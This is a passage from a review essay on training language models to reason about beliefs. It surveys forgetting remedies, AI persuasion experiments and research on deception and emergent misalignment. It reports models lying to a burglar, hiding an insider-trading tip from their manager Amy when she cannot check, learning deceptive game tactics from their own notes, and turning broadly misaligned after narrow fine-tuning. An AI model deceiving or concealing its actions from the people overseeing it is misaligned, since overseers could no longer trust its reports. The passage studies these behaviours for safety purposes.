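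Replay is less effective in a model with no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained two tiny models, one on 20 tokens of text per parameter and the other on 17,000. The model trained on less text could improve its Spanish without losing English, but the other could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. The smallest models in the belief experiments might also lack spare capacity, since developers often train small models on very large amounts of text.

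Another common precaution is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 correction is the product of a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 one, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of the 16.8 million in full fine-tuning. But limiting how many numbers can change doesn't limit how much the answers change, so LoRA doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its other abilities. Shinoda and colleagues used a rank-16 correction, and their SocialIQa score still fell by 17.2 points. The models that scored zero on MATH in the HyperRepair experiments were also trained with LoRA. In one of Marek and colleagues' comparisons, a model trained with LoRA learned less and forgot more than one trained with full fine-tuning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, however, found little loss of general ability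 with LoRA.

Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, weight each training example by exp(−ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the original model's loss on that example and τ is the median loss. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 on the median example, that example gets a weight of 0.37. An example with a probability of 0.9 then gets 0.94, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets 0.06. When they trained the small model Gemma 2 2B on mathematics, this weighting preserved 5.4% more accuracy on earlier tasks than training without it, but lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.8%.

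The method suits belief training badly in that it mostly ignores the examples that are hardest for the model, which a developer would most like the model to learn. It was also unreliable when Tang, Wang and colleagues tried it. It raised the MATH score of the Qwen model trained on voice commands from 0.0 to 9.8, but lowered the score of the model trained on contracts from 3.6 to 0.3.

### Repairing a model after training

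Other methods compensate for lost abilities without changing the fine-tuned model. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) puts the fine-tuned model's answer into the original model's prompt. The original model then writes the reply that the user sees, with instructions to rely on the fine-tuned model's answer unless it contains a definite error.

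In tests of 19 pairs of models on mathematics, programming and nutrition, SFT lowered general abilities by 33.2 points on average. The combined system recovered 94.2% of that loss and kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning. The nutrition models show how an answering habit can spread too far. One of them, fine-tuned to estimate the nutrients in a meal, gave a carbohydrate value for the message "Hello, world!". The share of such messages that the models recognised as unrelated to food fell from 98.8% to 22.6% after SFT, and the combined system brought it back to 98.0%.

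This arrangement could suit belief training well. A belief-trained model could note what the user misunderstands about `sorted`, and the original model, with its programming ability intact, could write the reply. Zhou and colleagues' pair of coding agents already works in a similar way. However, every request needs two models.

HyperRepair needs only one model and its add-on. The add-on includes a gate that uses the prompt to set how strongly the model is corrected. The correction should be full for general questions and zero for questions from the fine-tuning task. Normally, a developer would train a new add-on for every fine-tuned model. Tang, Wang and colleagues instead trained a second network to produce the add-on from the differences between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original's on 150 ordinary prompts. On average, the repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models'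 general scores and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' scores on their own tasks.

The gate works best when a prompt clearly belongs to one side. The request about `sorted` calls for both programming and belief tracking, and the repair experiments didn't test mixtures like this. Tang, Hua and colleagues tested some mixed prompts, such as mathematics problems that also set rules for how to write the answer. On these, SFT raised mathematical accuracy from 40.6% to 65.0% but lowered compliance with the rules from 50.1% to 21.3%. The combined system scored 64.0% on accuracy and 45.8% on compliance.

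Only two of these remedies have a result from mental-state training behind them, and neither experiment set out to test a remedy.

| Method | Best evidence from other tasks | Result with mental-state training |
|---|---|---|
| RL on the model's own answers | Little forgetting in mathematics, science and tool use | GSM8K fell by 0.3 to 2.8 points (Lu and colleagues) |
| Low-rank updates | Mixed | SocialIQa fell by 17.2 points (Shinoda and colleagues) |
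| Fresh SFT answers for each pass | Much less forgetting than ordinary SFT | Not tested |
| Self-generated replay | Almost no forgetting after training on Verilog | Not tested |
| More weight on easy examples | Modest gains, with some failures | Not tested |
| Original model answers with the trained model's reply in view | Recovered 94.2% of the loss | Not tested |
| Generated add-on network | Restored 93.4% of the original general score | Not tested |

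("Not tested" means that the work on the method included no test on belief stories.) There is no obvious reason why the untested methods would fail on belief stories. Those with one-word answers look much like the contract labels and voice commands that caused similar damage. It is harder to tell whether a remedy would also undo the benefit of the training. A method that keeps a model close to its old answers might also keep it from using what it infers about people, and a GSM8K score wouldn't show that.

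### Refusals and other safety behaviour

Researchers may test mathematics first because it is easy to score. It would be more serious if training made models less likely to refuse dangerous requests, but neither Lu and colleagues nor Shinoda and colleagues tested for this. The nearest evidence comes from Gong, Chen and colleagues, whose trained Llama models received lower ethics ratings for their emotional-support replies. Those ratings describe how the models spoke to people in distress, and a model can get worse at that without becoming more willing to help someone make a weapon.

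Fine-tuning a model on belief stories might make it less likely to decline requests that it should, because each belief question trains it to always give an answer. Something similar happened with the nutrition models. Most of the time, they no longer flagged messages that had nothing to do with food and gave an estimate anyway.

Training a model to give bare answers could also make a test of refusals misleading. A model that replies to everything in one or two words can't give usable instructions for making a poison, so it may look safe on a test that counts harmful replies. If a developer later restored its ability to write at length but not its refusals, the harmful replies would appear only then. Developers therefore need to test refusals after the belief training and again after any attempt to recover the lost abilities.

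## Whether better belief modelling makes models more persuasive

Mental-state training can make a model more persuasive even if its mathematics scores and refusals don't change. On the cautious view, this will happen if a weak grasp of other people's beliefs had limited the model's persuasiveness. Evidence from two 2026 experiments is mixed. In one, a small model became much more persuasive once it learned to use predictions of its opponent's beliefs. In the other, a stronger model persuaded people well but hardly ever asked what they believed.

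### Training a persuader to use its opponent's beliefs

In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) used RL to train the language model Qwen2.5-3B to argue for claims on controversial topics. Its opponent was the larger Qwen2.5-7B, which they had told to disagree at the start. Each model took three turns.

Before every turn, the persuader received a list of three objections the opponent might hold, with an estimate of how strongly it held each one. The persuader wrote the objections, and a small separate classifier estimated the opponent's agreement with each one from the conversation so far. In an argument about the US vice presidency, for example, the list included the points that the vice president takes over if the president dies (estimated agreement 7 out of 8) and can break ties in the Senate (4 out of 8). The opponent might give way on the second point, since its estimated agreement was lower.

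The reward depended on how far the opponent moved. After each exchange, the opponent rated its agreement with the claim from 0 to 4 and did the same for the opposite claim, because language models sometimes agree with both. If a is the rating of the claim and b the rating of its opposite, the agreement score is

$$S = 0.5 + \frac{a - b}{8}$$

which runs from 0 to 1. The reward for a turn is the change in this score, divided by the largest change that was possible in that direction:

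$$r = \begin{cases} \dfrac{S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}}{1 - S_{\text{before}}} & \text{if the score rises or stays the same} \\[2ex] \dfrac{S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}}{S_{\text{before}}} & \text{if it falls} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the opponent first rates the claim 1 and its opposite 3, so S is 0.25. If both ratings become 2, S rises to 0.5 and the reward is 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33. A rise from 0.75 to 0.875 is half as large but earns 0.125/0.25, or 0.5. The reward divides each rise by the distance left to 1 because the last doubts are the hardest to remove. Smaller terms rewarded the right format and penalised repetition and excessive length, but none depended on whether the arguments were true.

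Han and colleagues also trained a near-matched control, a copy of the model that received the same RL but not the information about the opponent. They tested all the models on three sets of topics, against the opponent from training and two others. The table gives the average rise in agreement, in percentage points.

| Persuader | Qwen2.5-7B (used in training) | Llama 3.1 | Phi-4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
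| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 8.44 | 5.38 | 21.47 | 11.76 |
| With RL alone | 14.70 | 12.88 | 16.21 | 14.60 |
| With RL and belief information (ToMAP) | 19.19 | 11.25 | 21.99 | 17.48 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 10.16 | 3.25 | 24.20 | 12.54 |

On average, the belief information added 2.88 points to what RL achieved alone, and the small model overtook GPT-4o. When the researchers repeated the training with Llama 3.2, also a 3-billion-parameter model, RL alone raised the average from 12.37 to 21.76, and adding the belief information raised it to 24.35. The belief information therefore added a similar amount for both models, while the gain from rewarding persuasion alone varied a lot.

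### Information that helps only after training

The same list of objections and attitudes did not help the untrained model, which scored 8.44 without it and 8.18 with it against Qwen2.5-7B. Larger untrained models gained 1.5 points at most. Gu and colleagues found the same gap between knowing a belief and acting on it in the mouldy Pringles example, and RL closed it for the one purpose of persuasion.

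However, the trained model depended on the list. When Han and colleagues removed the list, the model's score fell from 19.19 to 14.47, about the same as that of the model that had never seen such information (14.70). The training had taught the model to use a description of its opponent's mind, but had not noticeably taught it to work out that description for itself.

The estimated attitudes mattered more than the objections. A version trained with the objections alone averaged 11.86, worse than plain RL. A version trained with the opponent's true attitudes, which the researchers obtained by asking the opponent, reached 19.42, barely more than the version with estimates. The classifier picked the right one of five attitude levels only 60% of the time, so fairly rough estimates of the opponent's beliefs worked almost as well as the true attitudes.

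This is good evidence that information about beliefs can make a model more persuasive. It is weaker evidence about mental-state training, because the model was rewarded for persuasion itself and given outside information about its opponent, while fine-tuning on false-belief tasks such as Sally-Anne provides neither.

The advantage also didn't carry over reliably to other opponents. Against Llama 3.1, ToMAP did slightly worse than RL alone. Against Phi-4, it did better than RL alone but hardly better than the untrained model. One likely reason is that the classifier had learned only from conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. Against two larger opponents, including GPT-4o mini, the average gain was 2 points.

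Every opponent was a language model, and people may respond to different arguments. Human experts read 100 of the conversations and judged where the opponent stood at the end, and their judgements matched the opponent's own rating 78% of the time. This agreement supports using the ratings to measure what the opponent expressed, but it doesn't show that the same arguments would have persuaded a person.

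### Whether a more logical persuader is less manipulative

Han and colleagues had GPT-4o label the persuasion techniques in the conversations, and ToMAP's seem closer to skilled debating than to deception. Compared with the untrained model, ToMAP more often started from common ground, conceded points and answered objections before the opponent raised them. It relied less on rhetoric and on appeals to what everyone else thinks.

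*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves them free to weigh these up. Manipulation gets around people's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The paper counts manipulation as a harm in itself, even when it fails or leaves the person no worse off. The European Union's AI Act is narrower and bans manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

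By these definitions, ToMAP's style is closer to rational persuasion, but a label such as "common ground" doesn't show whether an argument is honest. In the earlier example of the used laptop with the failing battery, a seller who works out that the buyer worries only about cracked screens could calmly concede that screens do crack, explain how to check for damage and point out that this screen is flawless. Everything the seller says is logical and true, and it keeps the buyer's attention away from the battery. A system that labels techniques would record a concession, evidence and an answer to an objection. An observer would have to know about the battery to call this manipulation.

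Counting obviously manipulative language has a different weakness, which is that the count may not track how often a model changes people's views. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran experiments on public policy, investments and food supplements with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. About two-thirds discussed a topic with Gemini 3 Pro, and the rest read one-sided information cards. Some copies of the model had instructions to use manipulative techniques such as guilt, fear and false urgency. Others had only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. In the policy conversations, such techniques appeared in 30.3% of replies from the copies told to use them and 8.8% of replies from the others. Yet the two versions didn't differ significantly in how often they changed people's views on policy, and both did better than the cards.

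For investments, telling the model to manipulate did strengthen the beliefs of more people. So a developer can't infer how persuasive a model is from how manipulative it sounds, and mental-state training could change either one without the other.

### A game that requires finding out what someone thinks

In ordinary arguments, it is hard to tell whether a persuader succeeded by understanding its listener or just by having good arguments. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) presents a game called MindGames, designed to separate the two. It tests planning theory of mind, the ability to find out what another person knows and wants and use that to plan how to change what they believe or do. By contrast, the Sally and Anne test only requires predicting where someone will look for an object, and someone could pass it with the rule that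 people look for things where they left them.

In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, so there are nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, while the target is missing four. If the target learns only a certain two of the missing facts, it will choose the persuader's favourite, but if it learns all four, it will choose a different proposal.

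Suppose the proposals are AI policies, the persuader wants proposal A, and the target likes safety, fast development and public trust. The target gives a proposal one point for each effect it likes and subtracts one for each it dislikes. The facts below come from an example by Moore and colleagues, but the starting scores are invented.

| What the target has learned | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
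| Nothing new | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development, and C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also that B speeds up development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

To win, the persuader has to reveal the two helpful facts and say nothing about B. A persuader who reveals everything loses, and so does one who only praises A, because that leaves A and C tied and the target then keeps its first choice.

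The target in the original game is a simple program. It treats the facts it receives as true and answers questions about its information and preferences, but it discloses nothing unless asked and does not respond to rhetoric. In the revealed condition, the persuader can see the target's information and preferences. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to ask about them.

Guessing rarely works. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two are fatal and five make no difference. A persuader who states n facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

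$$P = \frac{7^n - 2 \cdot 6^n + 5^n}{9^n}$$

Of the 9ⁿ possible sequences of n facts, 7ⁿ avoid both fatal facts. The formula subtracts the 6ⁿ of these that lack one necessary fact and the 6ⁿ that lack the other, then adds back the 5ⁿ that lack both, because they were subtracted twice. The chance of winning is highest when n is six, at 7.5%.

In 2025, the researchers tested OpenAI's o1-preview and 124 people. When players were told what the target knew and wanted, the model won 78% of its games and people won 22% of theirs. When this information was hidden, the model won 18% and people won 29%. The model mostly failed because it stated facts without first asking what the target knew and wanted. A hint to ask questions didn't fix this. But with the information still hidden, the model won 60% of games after seeing an example of a well-played one, and 80% when the rules made it choose on each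 turn between asking and telling. These two results come from only 20 games each, but they suggest that o1-preview could do most of what the game requires but didn't start by asking.

### From a rational program to real people

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, and then replaced the programmed target with people. In the second experiment, human targets role-played values that the researchers assigned and received a bonus for choosing well by those values. In the third, targets used their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey.

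| Target | Condition | o3 won (%) | Human persuaders won (%) | Games (o3, human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | hidden | 6 | 29 | about 200 each |
| Program | revealed | 65 | 22 | about 200 each |
| Person playing a role | hidden | 51 | 34 | 43, 44 |
| Person playing a role | revealed | 66 | 35 | 35, 62 |
| Person with own values | hidden | 43 | 37 | 23, 57 |
| Person with own values | revealed | 94 | 54 | 18, 48 |

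Against the program, o3 did no better than random guessing in the hidden condition. Against people, it won about half of its hidden games.

The results for human targets should be read with some caution. The difference between o3 and human persuaders was significant in the revealed conditions but not in the hidden ones, so o3 may have been no more persuasive than people in the hidden ones. The 94% figure comes from 18 games, 17 of them wins. The researchers also discarded many games, including 182 of 413 in the role-playing experiment and 224 of 422 in the third experiment, because the target's first choice didn't fit the target's own values. The remaining targets may have been unusually careful.

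The transcripts show that o3 didn't persuade people by finding out more about them. In hidden games with role-playing targets, it asked about their knowledge or values only 0.4 times per game, compared with 4.7 times when it faced the program. It stated 4.4 facts per game, more than twice as many as human persuaders did. Moore and colleagues also calculated that the facts o3 stated in the hidden role-playing games would have persuaded the program 2% of the time, whereas o3 persuaded 51% of the people.

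So something other than well-chosen facts moved the human targets. Some of it was probably rhetoric. In one game about school meals, o3 argued that too many options lead children to waste food, a claim that was not among the game's facts. Some of it was also goodwill. When two proposals have equal scores, the program always keeps its first choice, but a person may switch to the one the other player wants. Across the role-playing games, 20% of targets chose a different proposal from the program's that was just as good for them, 19% chose a better one, and almost none chose a worse one.

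### Two readings of the same games

Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion can work without planning theory of mind. If so, a model's success at changing minds is weak evidence that it understands them, and training it to understand them better may not make it much more persuasive. Human persuaders behaved similarly. They asked the program 6.1 questions per hidden game but asked role-playing targets only 1.6, and they still won about a third of their games with those targets. If people can persuade each other without modelling each other closely, a chatbot may be able to do the same.

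The same table supports a more worrying reading, because o3's success rate rose from 6% to 65% when it could see the program's information and preferences. Evidently o3 could already plan around someone's beliefs and lacked only the information about them. Unlike the small model in the ToMAP experiment, it needed no training to use that information. A system that gathered the information by other means, such as a memory of past conversations or a separate user-modelling agent like the one Zhou and colleagues built, might therefore make a strong model more persuasive without changing the model.

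The evidence that better belief modelling makes models more persuasive is strongest when the target is a program. When people played a role, telling o3 what they knew and valued raised its success rate from 51% to 66%, which could be chance. When people acted on their own values, the rate rose from 43% to 94%. This rise was significant in the main analysis but not when the researchers included more of the games they had discarded. People often volunteer what they want, so withholding this information hides less from o3 when the target is a person.

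Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 relies on associations between situations and strategies, whereas humans understand beliefs as causes of behaviour. The game can't establish this. As they acknowledge, o3 might also have failed because its planning or memory was limited, or because it expected a more cooperative partner. o1-preview improved after one example, which a bad habit would explain at least as well as a missing concept would.

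Newer models can plan around beliefs in at least one other setting. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the Sally and Anne story by asking models to cause the false belief. For example, a model might have to make Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she isn't. It can't talk to Liam, so it has to send the characters in and out of rooms in the right order. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants.

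All the models, like the people, were better at creating true beliefs than false ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about six times higher with true beliefs. Slater and colleagues call this a positive sign for alignment, but false beliefs may just be harder to create, because they require hiding something from a character as well as showing something. The model also directs every movement, so it never has to find out what a character has seen. The result shows that GPT-5 can do the planning that o3 did well in revealed games, but not whether GPT-5 would ask a stranger the right questions.

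### What changes people's minds in large trials

Much larger trials with people suggest that knowing about the listener adds little to political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the United Kingdom each discussed political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

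In some conditions, the model received the participant's starting opinion and their reasons for it in their own words. Some trained versions also used nine facts about the person, such as age and political party. Giving the model this information, a real-life counterpart of the revealed condition, increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average and never by more than 1 point, whereas a typical conversation shifted opinions by 9.4 points.

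Training for persuasion had a larger effect. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change the person's opinion, then had the chatbot generate at least 12 replies per turn and send the one with the largest predicted change. This raised the effect of the open-weight models by 2.32 points. A small Llama model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. Supervised fine-tuning on 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference.

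The ToMAP results show the same pattern. SFT on successful conversations raised the small model's average only from 11.76 to 12.49, while RL on the outcome raised it much more. In both experiments, the models gained most when the method directly selected for changed opinions. Predicting which reply will change someone's mind is a form of modelling people, but it doesn't require a model of that particular person's beliefs.

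Instructing the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Two techniques that rely on understanding the listener did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which involves drawing out people's experiences and listening to them. The most persuasive conversations contained the most checkable claims, but those claims tended to be less accurate.

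A trial with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, supports this explanation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In a separate test of charity donations from a £1 bonus, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

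The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its advantage disappeared and it was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching, even though it was no worse at understanding people. Its conversations then contained about 12 checkable claims, down from about 37.

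Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts. This comparison is weaker evidence because the persuaders chose their own approach.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### When knowing the listener should matter

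Smaller experiments have sometimes found larger benefits from tailoring. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), some debaters received anonymised personal information about their opponents. This made a language model significantly more persuasive but didn't help human debaters, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024). The survey also describes work in which ChatGPT's messages were generally more persuasive when it adapted them to people's psychological profiles, although the size of the effect depended on the trait and topic.

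These studies differed in what they tailored and how, and most used a few facts about a person, which are a poor substitute for their beliefs. Two people of the same age and party may oppose a policy for opposite reasons. Chatbots may soon have much better information. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that Claude and ChatGPT already store memories about their users and use them in their answers. The models in the large trials had no earlier conversations with the participants, so those trials don't show how much a year of conversations would add to a model's persuasiveness.

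How much belief modelling helps probably also depends on how much the persuader can say. One explanation that Hackenburg and colleagues give for their 2026 result is that making more claims raises the chance that a listener hears the one argument that works on them. Suppose each claim independently has a 5% chance of being that argument. With 37 claims, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95³⁷, or about 85%. With 12 claims, it is about 46%. A persuader who knew what the listener cared about could start with the right argument, which would help a little if they had time for 37 claims and much more if they had time for only 12. If this explanation is right, making many claims can substitute for understanding the listener, and understanding should matter most in short exchanges such as text messages and phone calls.

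Belief modelling should also matter more when people want different things. A good argument for a new railway may work on most voters, but in MindGames the targets' values varied at random, so no single argument could work on all of them. Selling the laptop is somewhere in between, because most buyers want a low price but only some care about battery life, and a buyer who does may not mention it.

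None of these experiments fine-tuned a model on false-belief stories and then had it try to persuade people. The results suggest that such training would have a small effect on a model that can already write long, well-informed arguments. The stories state who saw what, so a model can learn from them to draw inferences but gets no practice in asking questions, which is where o3 failed. Training in live conversation, like that of Hwang and colleagues, could teach a model to ask, especially if the reward depends on what the other person does afterward. A customer-service model trained this way to understand complaints might start by asking what the customer needs, and a sales team could use the same question to find out which of a product's faults to avoid mentioning to that customer.

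## Whether it makes models more able or more inclined to deceive

Hiding a product's faults to win over a customer is deception. Training a model for theory of mind could make it better at this kind of deception, and could also make it deceive more often.

Teaching children about other people's beliefs made them lie more, but nobody appears to have published an equivalent experiment on a language model with a matched control. The available evidence comes from tests of ordinary models, from games and from training on other material, so it is suggestive but not conclusive.

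### Belief reasoning and deception improved together

Hagendorff (2023), in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave ten models both false-belief questions and opportunities to deceive. In one deception task, a burglar asks the model which of two rooms contains an expensive item. The prompt gives the model the goal of preventing the theft, so the deceptive answer is the room without the item. In a harder, second-order version, the burglar expects a trick and will go to the room the model doesn't name, so the model has to name the room with the item. In a parallel set of tasks, the deception consisted of putting a misleading label on a box.

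| Model and task | First-order belief (%) | First-order deception (%) | Second-order belief (%) | Second-order deception (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, rooms | 98.8 | 89.6 | 85.8 | 5.8 |
| ChatGPT, labels | 83.3 | 97.9 | 93.8 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4, rooms | 99.2 | 98.3 | 95.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4, labels | 97.5 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 62.1 |

Older models such as GPT-2 did no better than guessing at deception. Across all ten models, those with higher first-order belief scores also tended to deceive better, with correlations of 0.61 for the rooms and 0.67 for the labels. But with so few models, a rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.61 runs from about −0.03 to 0.90, and even that treats several versions of GPT as independent.

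Even a firm correlation wouldn't show that better belief reasoning caused the better deception. Keller and Eisenmann attribute recent progress in language models to larger models, larger datasets and new fine-tuning methods, and any of these could improve both skills separately. For example, a model trained on more stories about burglars has also been trained on more examples of people lying to them.

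These abilities also don't always improve together. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, compared five small models before and after the general training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. All five became better at understanding plain stories and worse at predicting what a deceived person would do. The average probability that Llama-3-8B assigned to the correct one of two answers rose from 0.56 to 0.85 on plain stories and fell from 0.36 to 0.20 on stories about deceived people. Aoshima and Akiyama argue that safety tests should include theory of mind, but they found no suitable dataset for testing the deceiver's side.

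In Hagendorff's second-order tests, GPT-4 correctly predicted where a wary person would look 95.4% of the time, but it used the double bluff on the burglar only 11.7% of the time. A poor grasp of second-order beliefs can't explain most of that failure. When prompted to think step by step about everyone's intentions, beliefs and knowledge, GPT-4 used the double bluff 70.0% of the time, while ChatGPT didn't improve. So in 2023, more practice with belief questions would probably have added less to GPT-4's deception than prompting it to use what it could already infer.

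### What a deceptive answer reveals

Hagendorff's prompts describe what each person in the scenario knows and give the model a goal that requires deception. High scores therefore show that a model can find a lie that serves a given goal, not that it would adopt such a goal by itself. Hagendorff makes no claim about how inclined models are to deceive in general.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, explains why even an unprompted lie can be misleading evidence of deception. A program could flip one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it would trade and deny it. This would look like a cover-up, but the program would be denying the trade because of a coin flip, not in order to mislead anyone.

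Language models also choose their words partly at random. In tests of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, Shkolnikov found that the models sometimes gave a false answer even when they had assigned a higher probability to the true one. An experimenter who counts only false answers would record these as lies.

A better test changes what the other person knows and keeps everything else the same. In one of Shkolnikov's experiments, the model plays a trading system that has acted on a secret tip about a merger. Its manager, Amy, asks whether it received non-public information. In one version, Amy has already seen the tip, so a denial can't fool her. In the other, she knows only what the model reports. Gemma's preference for denying the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy didn't know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher.

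The differences were 59 and 25 points when the question was phrased positively, but only 8 and 1 when it was phrased negatively. Even so, both models took some account of what Amy knew when deciding whether to conceal the truth, although neither had received special training on beliefs for the experiment.

Mental-state training might widen this gap, because a model that better tracks what Amy knows can save its lies for when they will work. But the gap could also widen because the model stops telling pointless lies to a manager who already knows, and it would then lie less often overall. A developer would need to look at both rates, not only the difference.

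Shkolnikov also tested whether a motive was enough to produce a cover story. Some prompts gave the model a goal and explained that admitting the tip would cost it the profits. Others added a tactic, which was to tell Amy that the trade came from public analysis. The tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. This is somewhat reassuring about models that haven't been given a tactic, but it offers little protection against a dishonest user, who can supply one.

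### Learning to deceive from experience

In the party game Werewolf, villagers try to vote out the werewolves hidden among them. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) added a Jester, who wins only if the other players vote the Jester out. The Jester has to look like a werewolf to the villagers without looking like a Jester to the real werewolves, who lose if the Jester wins.

One model played all ten characters. After half of the games, the model wrote down tactical lessons for the Jester, and the next Jester read them. The model's parameters never changed.

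| Model | Jester wins without notes | Jester wins with notes | Lessons that contrast two impressions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4.8 |

The last column counts lessons about creating one impression while avoiding another. For instance, one of DeepSeek's lessons was to vote against someone other than the main suspect in order to look like a werewolf, but to do this only once that suspect had gone, to avoid looking like a villager. Mittal links DeepSeek's improvement to this deeper modelling of the other players.

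The link is weak. Llama improved without any lessons of this kind. When Mittal reran GPT-4.1 with randomly assigned roles and about 30 games per condition, its win rate as the Jester rose from 62.5% without notes to 93.3% with them. DeepSeek's improvement could also be due to chance, since a gap of at least four wins in either direction would occur about 18% of the time even if the notes made no difference.

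The Jester's success also partly reflects its opponents' mistakes. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1's werewolves helped vote out the Jester on the first day in 60–70% of games, which gave the Jester the win.

Still, the larger GPT-4.1 experiment suggests that a model can get better at deception by reading its own notes. If so, testing a model once after theory-of-mind training isn't enough when the product has a memory. An AI sales agent could record which evasions worked and become more deceptive without further training.

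### How narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour

A prompt alone can make a model more inclined to deceive. Hagendorff also ran the room and label tasks without a burglar or any other reason to mislead the person asking. ChatGPT and GPT-4 chose the misleading option 17% of the time on average. When the prompt first had them describe how they would outmanoeuvre rivals, even unethically, the rate rose to 63%.

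Fine-tuning can produce a more lasting change. In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave on unrelated ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes their experiment, in which a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

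When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, so learning to write insecure code can't be the whole cause. One explanation is that a model treats its training examples as evidence about the kind of author who would write them. Someone who quietly puts security holes in a customer's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but there is no reason to think that of a teacher who shows students the same holes.

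*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* finds that the misbehaviour depends on a pattern of activations that was in the model before fine-tuning. Blocking the core of this pattern during fine-tuning prevented the broad misbehaviour, and adding it to the original model produced it. This fits the idea that fine-tuning brings out a character the model could already play.

The misbehaviour can include dishonesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data lowered its score on MASK, an honesty benchmark, from 56.3% to 46.2%. Pushing the model's activations toward honesty then raised the score to between 74.6% and 79.4%, but about a fifth of its answers to other questions were still misaligned. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), models fine-tuned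 to be narcissistic, psychopathic or Machiavellian told an average of 1.44 deceptive lies in a test, compared with 1.03 for the original models.

The effects are uneven, which makes them easy to miss. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the amount of misbehaviour varies between questions, and that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning can help predict how it will behave afterwards. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with almost the same overall rate of misbehaviour can misbehave in very different ways. An overall score could therefore stay flat while lying increased and another fault decreased. The paper's benchmark, EMERGE, measures eight behaviours separately and uses matched controls trained on harmless data.

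### Whether stories about liars could have this effect

Stories about beliefs contain many secrets and lies. In *HI-TOM*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) included deceptive messages between characters in half of the stories. The assumptions given to the model with each story include that every character tends to lie.

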